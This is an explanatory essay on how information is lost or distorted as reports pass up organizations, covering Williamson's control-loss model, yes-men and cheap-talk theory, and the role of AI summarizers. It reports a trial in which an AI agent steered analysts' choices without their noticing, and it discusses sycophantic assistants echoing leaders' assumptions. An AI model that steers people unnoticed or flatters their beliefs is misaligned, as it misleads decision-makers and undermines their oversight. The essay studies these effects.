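# How AI Summaries Distort Information on Its Way Up an Organization

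## How reports reach the top, and where AI now sits

A reporting hierarchy is the chain of people who pass information about an organization's work from those who do the work to those who make decisions about it. A nurse tells a ward manager about a run of infections, the ward manager writes to the hospital's director, and some weeks later a health minister reads one line about the region. Each person shortens what they receive before passing it on. Since the early 2020s, many people in such chains have done part of this with AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot that answer questions and write text on request. Information can drop out or change its meaning at any step, whether a person or a program shortens it, and the leader at the top normally sees only the last version.

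### Why leaders depend on summaries

The leader of a large organization doesn't have time to read everything its staff write. Suppose an organization has five levels, or ranks in the hierarchy, and every manager has a span of control of eight, meaning that each directly oversees eight people. There are then 8 people on the second level, 64 on the third, 512 on the fourth and 4,096 at the bottom. If each person at the bottom writes one page a week and the leader reads a page in two minutes, reading all the pages would take about 137 of the week's 168 hours.

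So each manager reads eight pages and writes one. This happens at the fourth, third and second levels, which leaves the leader with eight pages, or 1/512 of what the staff wrote. A flatter organization has the same problem in different proportions. With a span of control of sixteen, four levels are enough for the same 4,096 people at the bottom. The leader then gets sixteen pages after two rounds of shortening, but each manager has to discard fifteen pages out of sixteen instead of seven out of eight.

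Compression means shortening a source to a fixed length, here one page, which forces the writer to leave something out. The writer must guess what the reader will need, often before anyone knows which decision is coming. Some guesses will be wrong, and some omissions will be strategic distortion, which is misreporting that serves the interests of the person reporting. Suppose an engineer inspects forty bridges and finds a cracked bearing on one, but the district manager writes in a summary that the bridges are in good condition overall. The omission is an error if the manager ran out of room or took the crack for routine wear. It is strategic distortion if the manager left the crack out because it would expose a skipped inspection the year before.

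The minister reads the same sentence in both cases, but the remedies differ. A longer page limit or a better template may fix the error without reducing the distortion. Errors by separate reporters also tend to partly cancel out, while reporters who share an incentive all shade their reports the same way. Both kinds of loss accumulate with each added level, and economists call the result control loss.

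How much an omission matters depends on what the reader has to decide. Information fidelity is the degree to which a summary leads its reader to the decision the full source would have supported. If a minister reads only a summary of an inspection report and postpones repairs that the full report shows are urgent, that is a decision flip. It can happen even when every sentence in the summary is true.

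A language model, the kind of program behind AI assistants, writes a summary one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it uses the source, the user's instructions and what it has written so far to calculate how probable each possible next fragment is, then adds one of the likely ones. Training on enormous amounts of text makes the summary fluent whether or not it is accurate. The basic procedure has no step that checks the finished sentences against the source, so a polished paragraph can omit the cracked bearing or assign it to the wrong bridge.

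### With the subordinate who drafts

An AI assistant can be used at any of three points as a report moves up an organization. The lowest is where a subordinate writes the report. The assistant follows the subordinate's instructions and works from whatever material the subordinate supplies. The subordinate can check the draft against the source, but the manager who receives the report usually has only the report and may not know that a program wrote part of it. Asking the assistant to cut the text to a page makes errors more likely, while asking it to make a delay sound minor uses it for strategic distortion.

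A subordinate with honest intentions can still pass on judgments that came from the program. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this in a randomized trial for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyzed a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The task included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the participants did not know it had been chosen at random.

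On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent leaned toward 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. But the recommendation follows from the analysis, and in an exploratory calculation the agent's leans on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common answer. Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's talking points, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

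The sample is small, and the assistant's leaning was set by coin flip, unlike that of ordinary assistants. Because both options were defensible, the trial could measure deference but not mistakes. The last figure matters most to a manager one level up, who in most cases would have found no sign in the recommendations, or in the analysts' attached reasons, that an AI had shaped them. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘The amazement is kind of wearing off a little bit’*, Sonny Tambe and Jeremy Korst, two leaders of a survey at the Wharton business school, think it may become a manager's job to recognize such work and say "that's AI."

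The share of reports that begin this way is hard to establish. The closest figure from a representative sample comes from Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026), economists at universities and central banks with no product to sell, who surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Around 70 percent of firms use AI in some form. The most common use is text generation with language models, at 41 percent of firms, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the findings. That 41 percent covers marketing copy and customer emails as well as internal reports.

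### In the middle, where reports merge

Further up, an AI assistant can combine many reports into one. It might condense forty regional updates into a two-page brief. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps on its own, might gather project records every Friday and write the status report. The instructions come from whoever set up the merge, perhaps a chief of staff, a planning office or a software team, and can stay in force long after those people have stopped thinking about them. Each drafter has seen one of the forty updates, the leader has seen none, and quite possibly nobody has read them all. A deputy who merged them by hand would at least have gone through them and could answer a question about them in the meeting.

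This position is the hardest to find in the statistics. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents the annual survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI among other things. In it, 40 percent of respondents from organizations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. Wharton Human-AI Research, a center at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, ran another survey with GBK Collective, which sells market research and analytics. Their press release, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (Business Wire, 2026), reports that 67 percent use agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17 percent let agents act autonomously.

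Neither survey separates using AI to merge reports from its other uses, and much of that use is in software development. In McKinsey's sample, 31 percent of the larger enterprises are scaling coding agents. Still, the figures suggest that large organizations, which have the most levels and the most reports to merge, are also the furthest along in adopting tools that can merge them.

A leader who hears the same thing from forty offices takes the agreement as evidence, but if all forty drafted their reports with one model, and the same model then merged the drafts, part of that agreement may come from the model. Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, a strategy director at the agency group Serviceplan, argues in the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) that AI narrows thinking inside organizations and that shared models create shared blind spots across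 them. Her argument is about strategy and doesn't measure reporting chains, but it is relevant to AI's position in the middle of them.

### With the leader who asks for a briefing

At the top, the assistant follows the leader's instructions and reads what the leader's account can open, which includes the inbox, subordinates' reports, and sometimes the underlying databases. The leader could in principle read these sources, but asks for a briefing to avoid doing so. The people who wrote the sources do not see the briefing, so they cannot object to it.

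Use of this kind is common, but estimates vary. *Hachette's CEO says AI shortcuts are creating a 'worse C-suite'* (Birchall, 2026) reports a survey of leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom by General Assembly and EZRA, in which 68 percent used AI to summarize documents and 58 percent to draft emails. The companies sell training and coaching, respectively, so both have a commercial interest in how leaders work. Davis and colleagues found that just over two-thirds of top executives regularly use AI for any purpose, a quarter do not use it at all, and average use is 1.5 hours a week. If both surveys were right about the same people, nearly every executive who uses AI would have to use it for summaries. More likely, the "leaders" in the first survey were a wider group than the "top executives" in the second.

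Time spent is a poor gauge of AI's influence here, because summaries are meant to save time. In ninety minutes a week, a leader can read eighteen five-minute briefings, each of which may replace a long report that the leader never opens.

Some chief executives have gone well beyond the average. Satya Nadella of Microsoft relies on AI agents to digest his inbox and prepare him for meetings, according to Birchall, who also quotes David Meadvin, a former Senate speechwriter: "We've had junior people doing news summaries since the beginning of time." In March, Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is building an agent to help him as chief executive, but added that details were scarce. Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg Builds An AI Agent CEO To Help Him Run Meta* (2026) says the agent retrieves answers that he would typically have to go through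 several layers of people to get. Such a tool can skip those layers only where it reaches original records. If the answer comes from a document that people in those layers wrote, whatever they left out is still missing.

There is less evidence about governments. The surveys by Davis and colleagues and by Wharton cover businesses, and no official count of how often ministers or heads of government consult an AI appears to be public. The existing work on governments is mostly argument. In a TIME opinion article, *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis."

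This could happen without any false statement. Suppose a president who believes that a rival government is bluffing asks an AI assistant for the evidence that it is bluffing. An assistant that does as it is told produces a well-ordered list of true items, and the assumption in the president's request now looks like a finding. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to move its answers towards what the user already believes or wants, would make matters worse. A human adviser may do the same thing, but an adviser's colleagues read the paper before it reaches the president, and one of them may point out that the president asked the wrong question.

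The danger also depends on how much weight leaders give to AI output. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* cites a study by SAP, which sells business software, in which 74 percent of top executives placed more confidence in AI for advice than in family and friends. Family and friends are a low bar for business advice, and a comparison with the executives' own staff would have been more informative.

In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, a reply to a South Korean journalist, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) doubts that there is a simple way to monitor a president's use of AI. Bryson argues that the more powerful people are, the more they need to be part of a network that holds power to account. Bryson also warns that a chatbot may cite a source that had no part in producing its answer. Someone therefore has to open the source and check whether it agrees with the answer, and an institution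 has to set aside people and time for that work.

### How leaders and staff describe the same workplace

Most figures on AI adoption come from people near the top of organizations, who answer on behalf of everyone below them. The Wharton survey helps show how much that matters. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), the October 2026 survey compared leaders' views with those of entry-level and mid-level employees for the first time. The 1,416 respondents all worked in the United States, and "leaders" ranged from managers to chief executives. Business Wire reports that 73 percent of leaders said AI had significantly changed workflows, compared with 58 percent of employees. The gap was wider on training, with 78 percent of leaders believing that employees received adequate AI training and 56 percent of employees agreeing.

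The training gap is stronger evidence than the workflow gap that leaders are misinformed. Leaders and junior staff do different work, so both could be right about workflows if AI has changed a director's week more than a clerk's. But both groups were asked about the same employee training, which employees know firsthand. The difference of 22 percentage points suggests that many leaders are mistaken about it, although the two groups may also differ on what counts as adequate.

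*Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports a similar divide in research by Asana, which sells software for managing work. Leaders rate the success of AI much higher than their staff do, and the gap is almost twice as wide in large organizations. Large organizations have more levels, so one would expect a wider gap if some bad news about AI is lost at each level. But they also differ from small ones in many other ways, so the survey can't show that the levels are the cause.

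Messages also lose detail on the way down. In *The Two Distinct Realities of AI Adoption*, a podcast for corporate communicators, Holtz and Hobson (2026) discuss a finding from Fresh that 28 percent of employees first see company news through an AI summary. A leader who announced a training program in detail may be sure that staff know about it, when some of them have seen only a two-line summary.

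The same gap in knowledge affects the adoption figures. An executive surveyed about whether the firm uses AI to generate text can answer only from what others have reported. That answer is likely to include official programs, perhaps described flatteringly, but not the analyst who runs the weekly report through a chatbot and tells nobody. The share of firms that generate text with AI may well be higher than the 41 percent that report doing so.

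## How losses add up from level to level

A fact can drop out on its way to the top without anyone hiding it. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett demonstrated this in experiments he described in 1920 and again in 1932, using a method he called serial reproduction. One person saw a short passage or a picture and reproduced it from memory. The next person saw only that reproduction and did the same, and so on down a chain. In one example, eighteen people in turn redrew a drawing of an owl, and the last version was recognizably a cat.

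Passages of text fared no better. Bartlett reported that "names and numbers rarely survive intact for more than a few reproductions," that events switched order, and that some conclusions turned into their opposites. The people in the chain had no reason to mislead anyone. Many were satisfied with their versions and believed they had left out, at most, something unimportant. In 2014, Henry Roediger and colleagues reviewed the later experiments and found that virtually all of them supported Bartlett's conclusion that more links in the chain mean a greater chance of error.

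A manager has an easier job than Bartlett's participants, because the manager can consult the report and question its writer. But managers also have to shorten the report, and they read it with expectations. In 1941 the psychologists Tresselt and Spragg gave people background information before a serial reproduction task, and found that it affected how much they distorted the material and in which direction. Honest errors therefore don't always cancel out. If every manager in a chain expects a project to go well, an ambiguous sentence about it may become a little more favorable at each level.

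### From the laboratory to the office

Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, applied the same idea to government in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). He called the problem "whispering down the lane." In an Econlib essay, Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson quote his claim that error would "increase exponentially with the increase in the number of persons" in the chain. He added that error would also grow with the complexity of the message. For example, an engineer might judge that a bridge is safe at present loads if someone inspects it every month. People passing this judgment up the chain can drop either condition and still report that the bridge is safe.

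A more recent Econlib article on how bureaucracies gather information gives an example of honest loss. Its author, who teaches in Louisiana, was describing a Massachusetts blizzard to students who had seen real snow only once. The storm had brought 40 inches of snow and sustained winds of 85 miles per hour, and to convey how serious it was, the author called it a "hurricane with snow." The students could ask what that meant, but an official two levels up might take the phrase literally and prepare for a hurricane, because asking the expert takes more time and trouble in a large organization.

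The economist Anthony Downs proposed in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) that under many common conditions distortions become "cumulative rather than self-correcting" as the number of levels rises. Top officials may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Downs built this theory on officials' self-interest, but in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) he also described a loss that occurs even when no one has a motive to distort. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) paraphrases him as saying that when many officials in turn condense a message before passing it on, the final version differs greatly in quality from the original.

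The 1964 paper is itself heavily condensed. Downs had to fit the argument of a book of about 180,000 words into 3,300, so he listed his hypotheses without the reasoning behind them. Readers learn that distortions accumulate under many conditions, but not which ones.

Kenneth Boulding, another economist, described the consequence for leaders in a lecture to the American Economic Association, published in 1966. He said that the larger and more authoritarian an organization is, the more likely the people at its top are to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds." He thought this might be the most basic reason organizations eventually stop gaining from growth.

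### Williamson's model

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, turned Boulding's remark into a mathematical model. He gave two reasons why adding a level leaves a leader knowing less about each part of the firm. Information has to pass through one more person, and a leader who was already fully occupied can take in news about the new staff only by giving up some detail about existing staff. Both apply even if everyone in the firm wants the same thing, and conflicting goals make the loss worse.

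Williamson put all of this into one number, α (alpha), the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. It covers errors in both instructions going down and reports going up, but for reports alone one can read it as the fraction of important information that survives each step. An organization with n levels has n − 1 steps between the bottom and the top, so if α is the same at every step, αⁿ⁻¹ of the information reaches the leader. With five levels and an α of 0.9, the leader gets 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

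For a single fact, such as the cracked bearing in the bridge inspection, the 66 percent is the probability that it reaches the minister if each step has a 90 percent chance of keeping it. Suppose ten equally important facts start at the bottom, and each survives or is lost independently of the others. On average, six or seven will reach the minister. The chance that all ten will is about 1.5 percent.

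This pattern differs slightly from the one Tullock described. The total loss is 10 percent after one step, then 19, 27 and 34 percent after the next three. It grows more slowly each time because there is less left to lose. Tullock was writing about noise, which can include false material that people add along the way, and α doesn't measure such additions separately.

To find the most profitable size for a firm, Williamson gave every manager the same span of control, s. A firm with n levels then has sⁿ⁻¹ production workers at the bottom. If each worker would produce one unit without losses, actual output is (αs)ⁿ⁻¹. The firm earns P per unit after the cost of materials. It pays each production worker a wage w₀, and the wage at each higher level is β (beta) times the wage of the level below. Adding a level multiplies the number of production workers by s but output by only αs. If α is below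 1, costs eventually catch up with revenue.

Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of economic theories of hierarchy, gives a formula for the number of levels at which profit is greatest, written n*:

n* = 1 + (1 / ln α) × ( ln(w₀/P) + ln(s/(s − β)) + ln(ln s / ln(αs)) )

ln is the natural logarithm. The best number of levels is finite whenever α is below 1 and grows without limit as α approaches 1.

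The formula is approximate. Each production worker costs the firm a wage, plus a share of a manager's wage, plus a smaller share of the wage of that manager's manager, and so on up. The formula adds these shares as if the chain of managers never ended. This makes little difference when the span is 5, the wage ratio β is 1.3 and the production wage is half the price. Counting only the managers who exist raises n* from 2.09 to 2.13 when α is 0.8, and by less than 0.01 when α is 0.9 or 0.95.

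The table below uses those values. The whole numbers of levels come from the full wage bill, without the approximation.

| Share kept at each step (α) | n* from the formula | Best whole number of levels | Production workers | Share that reaches the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 8 | 78,125 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 4 | 125 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 2 | 5 | 80% |

Wages explain why growth stops where it does. If a unit sells for $1, a production worker earns 50 cents. Each worker also needs a fifth of a manager who earns 65 cents, a twenty-fifth of a manager who earns 84.5 cents, and so on. Wages total nearly 68 cents per production worker, so the firm loses money once control loss cuts output below about 68 percent of what its workers could have produced. With α at 0.9, three steps between levels leave 73 percent and four leave 66 percent, so adding a fifth level turns a profit into a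 loss.

Small changes in the inputs change the results a great deal. With α at 0.9, n* is 4.1 if the production wage is 50 cents, 6.2 if it is 40 cents, and 2.3 if it is 60 cents. Raising α from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the best firm size from five production workers to 78,125. So the model gives a reason for a limit to exist, but nobody can use it to find an actual firm's limit without first measuring α to within a few hundredths.

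### How many levels reports pass through

Some real hierarchies have far more than five levels. Light (2017), in *People on People on People*, counted the levels in the US federal government. In 2002, nurses in veterans' hospitals reported through nine formal levels, five of them at the department's headquarters in Washington, and air traffic controllers reported through twelve. When Light added gatekeepers such as chiefs of staff, the count rose to nineteen for both.

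If every level kept 95 percent of what it received, 63 percent of a nurse's information would get through nine levels and 38 percent through nineteen. The 95 percent figure is only an illustration, since Light counted levels and did not measure losses. Few reports from a ward reach a cabinet secretary, and a chief of staff may forward a paper unchanged.

Instructions also take a long route. Light found that policy guidance for the nurses went through 43 sign-offs and their budgets through 63. Even if each policy sign-off preserved 99 percent of the original intention, only 65 percent would remain after all 43.

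In Williamson's model, a firm chooses the number of levels that maximizes its profit. Government departments add levels for other reasons, some of which have nothing to do with how well information travels. Across the cabinet departments, the number of different leadership titles rose from 17 in 1960 to 71 in 2016, although no department used all of them and Defense, which used the most, had 37. Light attributes some of this growth to departments copying one another's titles, and says past cuts didn't last partly because promotions offered a way around pay freezes.

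### If AI takes the place of some levels

If a program can merge forty reports, an organization may need fewer managers, and information may take fewer steps to reach the top. Whether the leader ends up better informed depends on how much of the information each remaining step keeps. Williamson wrote decades before such programs existed, so what follows is an inference from his model, and the values of α are illustrative.

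In the earlier example of an organization with five levels and α at 0.9, 66 percent reaches the leader. Suppose the organization removes two levels and has AI do the merging at the three that remain. If each of the two remaining steps now keeps only 80 percent, 64 percent reaches the leader, slightly less than before. Removing the levels helps only if each remaining step keeps more than 81 percent.

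In the extreme case, an assistant reads everything written at the bottom and summarizes it for the leader in one step. That step would have to keep only 66 percent to do as well as the old chain, but with fewer levels, each summary has to condense more pages. In the five-level organization of 4,096 staff described earlier, a manager with a span of eight turns eight pages into one. With three levels, the span has to be 64, and each merge turns 64 pages into one.

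Williamson allowed for this in an extended version of the model, in which α falls as the span of control rises. Mookherjee gives the equation as α = exp(−ks²), where k is a constant. If a manager with a span of eight keeps 90 percent, one with a span of sixteen keeps only 66 percent. The leader of the flatter organization, with a span of sixteen and four levels, would then receive 28 percent, compared with 66 percent in the taller one.

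The squared term makes this a harsh penalty, and Mookherjee observes that one of the extended model's results seems to depend on that equation. The equation also describes managers who run short of time and attention. A program can get through 64 pages in moments, so its losses may follow a different curve. It would take an experiment to find out whether the program misses more as the number of pages grows.

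AI can also add steps without adding levels, so the organization chart doesn't show them. Suppose there are still five levels, but at every step a program condenses the material before a manager writes the final version. If the program keeps 97 percent and the manager keeps 90 percent of that, each step keeps about 87 percent, and the leader gets 58 percent instead of 66. A manager who compares the program's draft with the source can recover what it left out, but that uses some of the time the program saved.

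Multiplying the shares also assumes that each step loses the same proportion of what is left. That may not hold if one model does the merging at every level. A detail that the model keeps the first time may survive every later round, so losses would grow more slowly than the formula predicts. But a kind of detail that it tends to drop could disappear from all the branches at once, and then no colleague's report would contain it either. Experiments on chains of models can measure these losses directly.

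### Doubts about the model

Williamson assumed a value for α and did not explain it. Bartlett's experiments make some loss at each step plausible, but they give no reason to expect a loss of 10 percent rather than 1 percent in an office. Economists have since tried to derive α from the incentives of managers and workers. Mookherjee reviewed four decades of this work and concluded that it had not yet fully succeeded.

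The share α may also depend on the number of levels in the hierarchy. Economic theory suggests that middle managers should pass up more ideas when a superior will recheck them, because the superior can reject a weak idea but can do nothing with a good one that never arrives. But Reitzig et al. point out that the two disciplines that had addressed the question had done so only in theory, and that their predictions conflict. If managers in fact pass up less when there are more levels above them, an extra level does harm both by adding a step and by lowering α at the existing steps.

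The assumption that losses only accumulate is also questionable, because managers can correct some errors. A manager who receives eight hospital reports, seven with infection rates near 2 percent and one with 20 percent, may phone the eighth hospital, discover a misplaced decimal point, and send up a better report than the one that came in. If managers could recover half of what each step would otherwise lose, α would rise from 0.9 to 0.95, and a leader five levels up would get 81 percent instead of 66. But managers can correct only what looks wrong next to something else, such as a neighboring report or last month's figures, so they wouldn't notice a missing sentence about one bearing.

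Errors can also compound over time, because leaders decide what to ask about based on what they already know. A minister who has never heard of the cracked bearing won't ask about it, and a manager who reports only what the minister asks for will leave it out again next month. Williamson's model describes an organization at a single moment, so it doesn't account for this kind of decline.

*Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) also questions whether loss of control has to limit a firm's size. In its model, the loss comes from people working less than they should. Supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates, so the more subordinates they have, the less likely they are to find out how much any one of them worked. The firm withholds pay for time it knows a worker spent idle, and pays the full wage when it doesn't know how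 much the worker did. Supervisors can be idle too, so they have supervisors of their own, up to the owner.

Whether a firm can keep growing by adding levels depends on whether employees know when someone is checking their work. Suppose they don't, and an owner could earn $100 a day doing production work alone or $120 supervising five workers. The firm can repeat this arrangement at every level by making a worker a supervisor and hiring five new workers below. For each full working day, it gives up $100 of production and gains $120. Everyone faces the same chance of a check as before, so nobody has a reason to work less. Each new level adds to profit, and the firm can grow without limit.

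If employees do know when someone is checking, and work only then, the firm needs five full weeks of supervision to get half a week of work from each of ten workers. The supervisors also work only when watched, so they need five weeks of supervision too, as does every level above them. Eventually the owner has to supply the five weeks but has only one. Mookherjee notes that the limit disappears again if some random audits are possible.

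This result weakens the idea that poor incentives by themselves explain why firms stop growing. It has less bearing on lost information, because Calvo and Wellisz assumed that supervisors report their findings honestly and without error. Even in a firm where people at every level work hard, information could still change into something quite different as it is passed up.

A later model by Qian (1994), which Mookherjee also reviews, combines the two approaches. Qian assumed that the effort of every supervisor and every production worker multiplies the firm's revenue. If nobody can work at full effort, revenue falls toward zero as levels are added, which again limits the firm's size. Mookherjee objects that Qian gives no reason why a supervisor's effort should affect revenue except through the workers below, and suggests that managers may do more than supervise. One obvious possibility is that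 they pass on information, but Qian's model does not include this.

Even where α is well below 1, the leader is better off without some of what is lost. The Nautilus Institute cites Downs's point that the longer messages are, the fewer people an official can hear from. A leader who reads for five hours a week, at two minutes a page, can read one page each from 150 people or ten pages each from 15. If every level passed on everything, the leader of 4,096 staff would be back to 137 hours of reading a week.

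A larger bureaucracy of experts collects more information but transmits it less reliably, according to the Econlib article on information gathering. With a span of five and α at 0.9, each new level multiplies the number of sources by 5 and the total information that reaches the leader by 4.5. The leader may therefore know more about the world than the head of a small office, but less about any one part of it.

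How much of this loss an organization can tolerate depends on its task. A minister dividing a repair budget among regions can do reasonably well with two-thirds of the relevant facts, but a minister deciding whether to close one bridge may need a single fact from the missing third. Tullock, whom Haeffele and Hobson quote in their Econlib essay, thought some tasks require a hierarchy too large to achieve the coordination they need. He advised against setting up organizations that need perfect coordination to succeed.

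## Why subordinates shade their reports

Someone may also leave the cracked bearing out of the summary because they gain by doing so. Economists have modeled two motives for this, without assuming that people are unusually dishonest. A subordinate may report what the manager already seems to believe, because the manager will judge the report against that belief. Or the subordinate may want a different decision from the one the manager would make with all the facts.

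### Guessing what the manager thinks

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) models firms that judge workers by a supervisor's opinion because they have no objective measure of the work. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model plainly in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. A manager needs to know some number, such as how many weeks late a project will be. An analyst can investigate, and working harder makes the finding more accurate. The manager can't observe that work and has only a rough impression of the delay to check the report against, so the manager pays more the closer the report comes to that impression.

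This does reward effort, because the manager's impression is roughly right on average, so an analyst who gets closer to the truth also tends to get closer to that impression. Problems arise when the analyst can find out what the manager thinks.

Suppose the analyst's investigation points to a delay of 10 weeks, with a typical error of 1 week. The manager's impressions have a typical error of 2 weeks. A remark in a meeting suggests that the manager expects 4 weeks, and guesses from such remarks are typically off by about 2.2 weeks. If pay falls with the square of the gap between the report and the manager's impression, the analyst earns most by reporting a best guess of that impression. With independent, bell-shaped errors and no other expectations about the delay, the weight on the analyst's own finding is

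h² / (a² + m² + h²)

where a, m and h are the typical errors of the analyst's finding, the manager's impression and the hint. That comes to 5 / (1 + 4 + 5), or one half, so the analyst reports 7 weeks. Without the hint, the analyst would have reported 10.

A manager who knows the formula can allow for the shading but can't remove it, because the manager doesn't know how the analyst read the remark. The manager could estimate the delay to within about 0.9 weeks by combining an honest report with the first impression. With the shaded report, the typical error is about 1.5 weeks, compared with 2 weeks for a manager who has no analyst.

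A larger bonus gives the analyst more reason to investigate the project, but also more reason to study the manager. If the analyst halves the error in the hint, the weight on the analyst's own finding drops to one fifth and the report falls to 5.2 weeks. Halving the error in the investigation as well raises the report only to 5.4 weeks. The stronger incentive therefore leads to more work but a less honest report. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better without incentive pay, because workers then stay honest, though they have less reason to work hard. The desire to conform also makes the firm more likely to centralize its decisions.

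Comparing several analysts' reports doesn't solve the problem. If each analyst earns more for agreeing with the rest, they all gain by finding out what the others plan to write.

Hanson objects that real managers don't behave as the model predicts. In the model, a manager who reveals an opinion before the work begins can no longer reward that work, so managers should keep quiet until the report is in. But real managers surrounded by yes-men typically make their views clear. Hanson suggests that this is because they have bosses too, who may think less of managers whose own staff disagree with them. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the problem continues even though managers could remedy it simply by keeping quiet.

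*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) disputes that firms have to choose between effort and honesty. It shows that under an optimally designed contract, the worker will both work hard and report truthfully. Prendergast's result therefore depends on which contracts a firm can use, and many managers have little more than an annual rating to work with.

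A manager could also reward people for early warnings. Managers usually want these warnings so they can step in and change how a project turns out, but Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, show that rewarding warnings has no drawback only if the manager doesn't step in. Once the manager does, the outcome is a weaker sign of how hard the subordinate worked, so rewarding good outcomes does less to encourage effort.

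### What a biased report can still tell the reader

Unlike the analyst in the first model, subordinates in many organizations care what the manager decides. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis of that case. It deals with cheap talk, which means messages that the sender can send without effort or penalty and the receiver can't verify. One person knows a fact and sends a message about it, and another then makes a decision that affects both.

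Suppose a minister must set a repair grant for a district whose true need is anywhere from zero to $15 million, with every amount equally likely. The minister wants to grant exactly what the district needs. The district manager knows the need but wants $750,000 more. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, uses a similar pair, a chief executive and a regional manager who may want to build an empire. If the need is m and the grant is y, both as fractions of the full range, the payoffs are

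minister: −(y − m)²  
district manager: −(y − (m + b))²

The bias b is 1/20 here, because $750,000 is one twentieth of $15 million.

If the minister believed exact figures, a manager who needed $6 million would ask for $6.75 million. The minister would learn to subtract $750,000, the manager would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. Sobel and Crawford proved that the manager can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the need falls in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected part of the proof and confirmed the theorem.

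To find the ranges, suppose the manager can report that the need is low, medium or high. The minister grants the midpoint of whichever range the manager reports. A manager whose need lies on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between reporting one and reporting the other. That manager's preferred grant, which is the boundary plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. This holds at every boundary only if each range is 4b longer than the one below it.

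With b at 1/20, 4b is 3/15. If the lowest range has length x, the three lengths are x, x + 3/15 and x + 6/15. They must add up to 1, so x is 2/15 and the cut-offs are at 2/15 and 7/15. A fourth range wouldn't fit, because the four lengths would add up to more than 1 even if the lowest were zero.

A "low" report means a need of up to $2 million and brings a grant of $1 million. "Middling" covers $2 million to $7 million and brings $4.5 million. "High" covers $7 million to $15 million and brings $11 million, so districts that need $8 million and $14 million send the same report. Reports are vaguest at the top because the manager wants to exaggerate the need. A manager who needs $6 million would gladly claim slightly more, so the next report up has to bring a grant too large for that manager to want.

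The average grant equals the average need, so the minister isn't fooled on average. But individual grants differ from the need by about $1.9 million, two and a half times what the manager wanted to add. This hurts the manager too, who would gain from any way of proving the true figure. The minister would do better to let the manager set the grant, because it would then be too high by only $750,000 each time.

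The table shows how the result changes with the bias. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Extra the manager wants | Bias (b) | Most messages that can be credible | Typical error in the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.75 million or more | 1/4 or more | 1 | $4.3 million |
| $1.5 million | 1/10 | 2 | $2.6 million |
| $750,000 | 1/20 | 3 | $1.9 million |
| $300,000 | 1/50 | 5 | $1.2 million |
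| $150,000 | 1/100 | 7 | $0.9 million |

If managers send the same message whatever the facts, the minister learns nothing from it, which game theorists call babbling. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that talk can never be informative if the two sides have directly opposed interests. Babbling is also possible when the bias is small, because a minister who ignores all reports gives managers no reason to make them informative.

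*Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2024) applies this to status meetings in which "We're on track" has come to mean nothing. The comparison is useful, but in the example above, babbling becomes unavoidable only when the bias reaches a quarter of the range. Most managers and engineers on the same project probably differ by less than that, so a meaningless status report may be a habit they could break.

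The finding that reports are vaguest at the top also has exceptions. In Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015), the sender chooses what to find out, at a cost, and reports can be more precise at the high end. The basic model also has only one sender. When several compete for a superior's favor, as Chinese officials did over harvest figures in 1958, each one's exaggeration can push the others to exaggerate more.

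### When a deputy passes the message on

In a hierarchy, a district manager's message usually reaches the minister through someone else. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) cites a 2013 study of such chains by Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada to support the point that intermediaries with their own objectives have reason to distort what they pass on.

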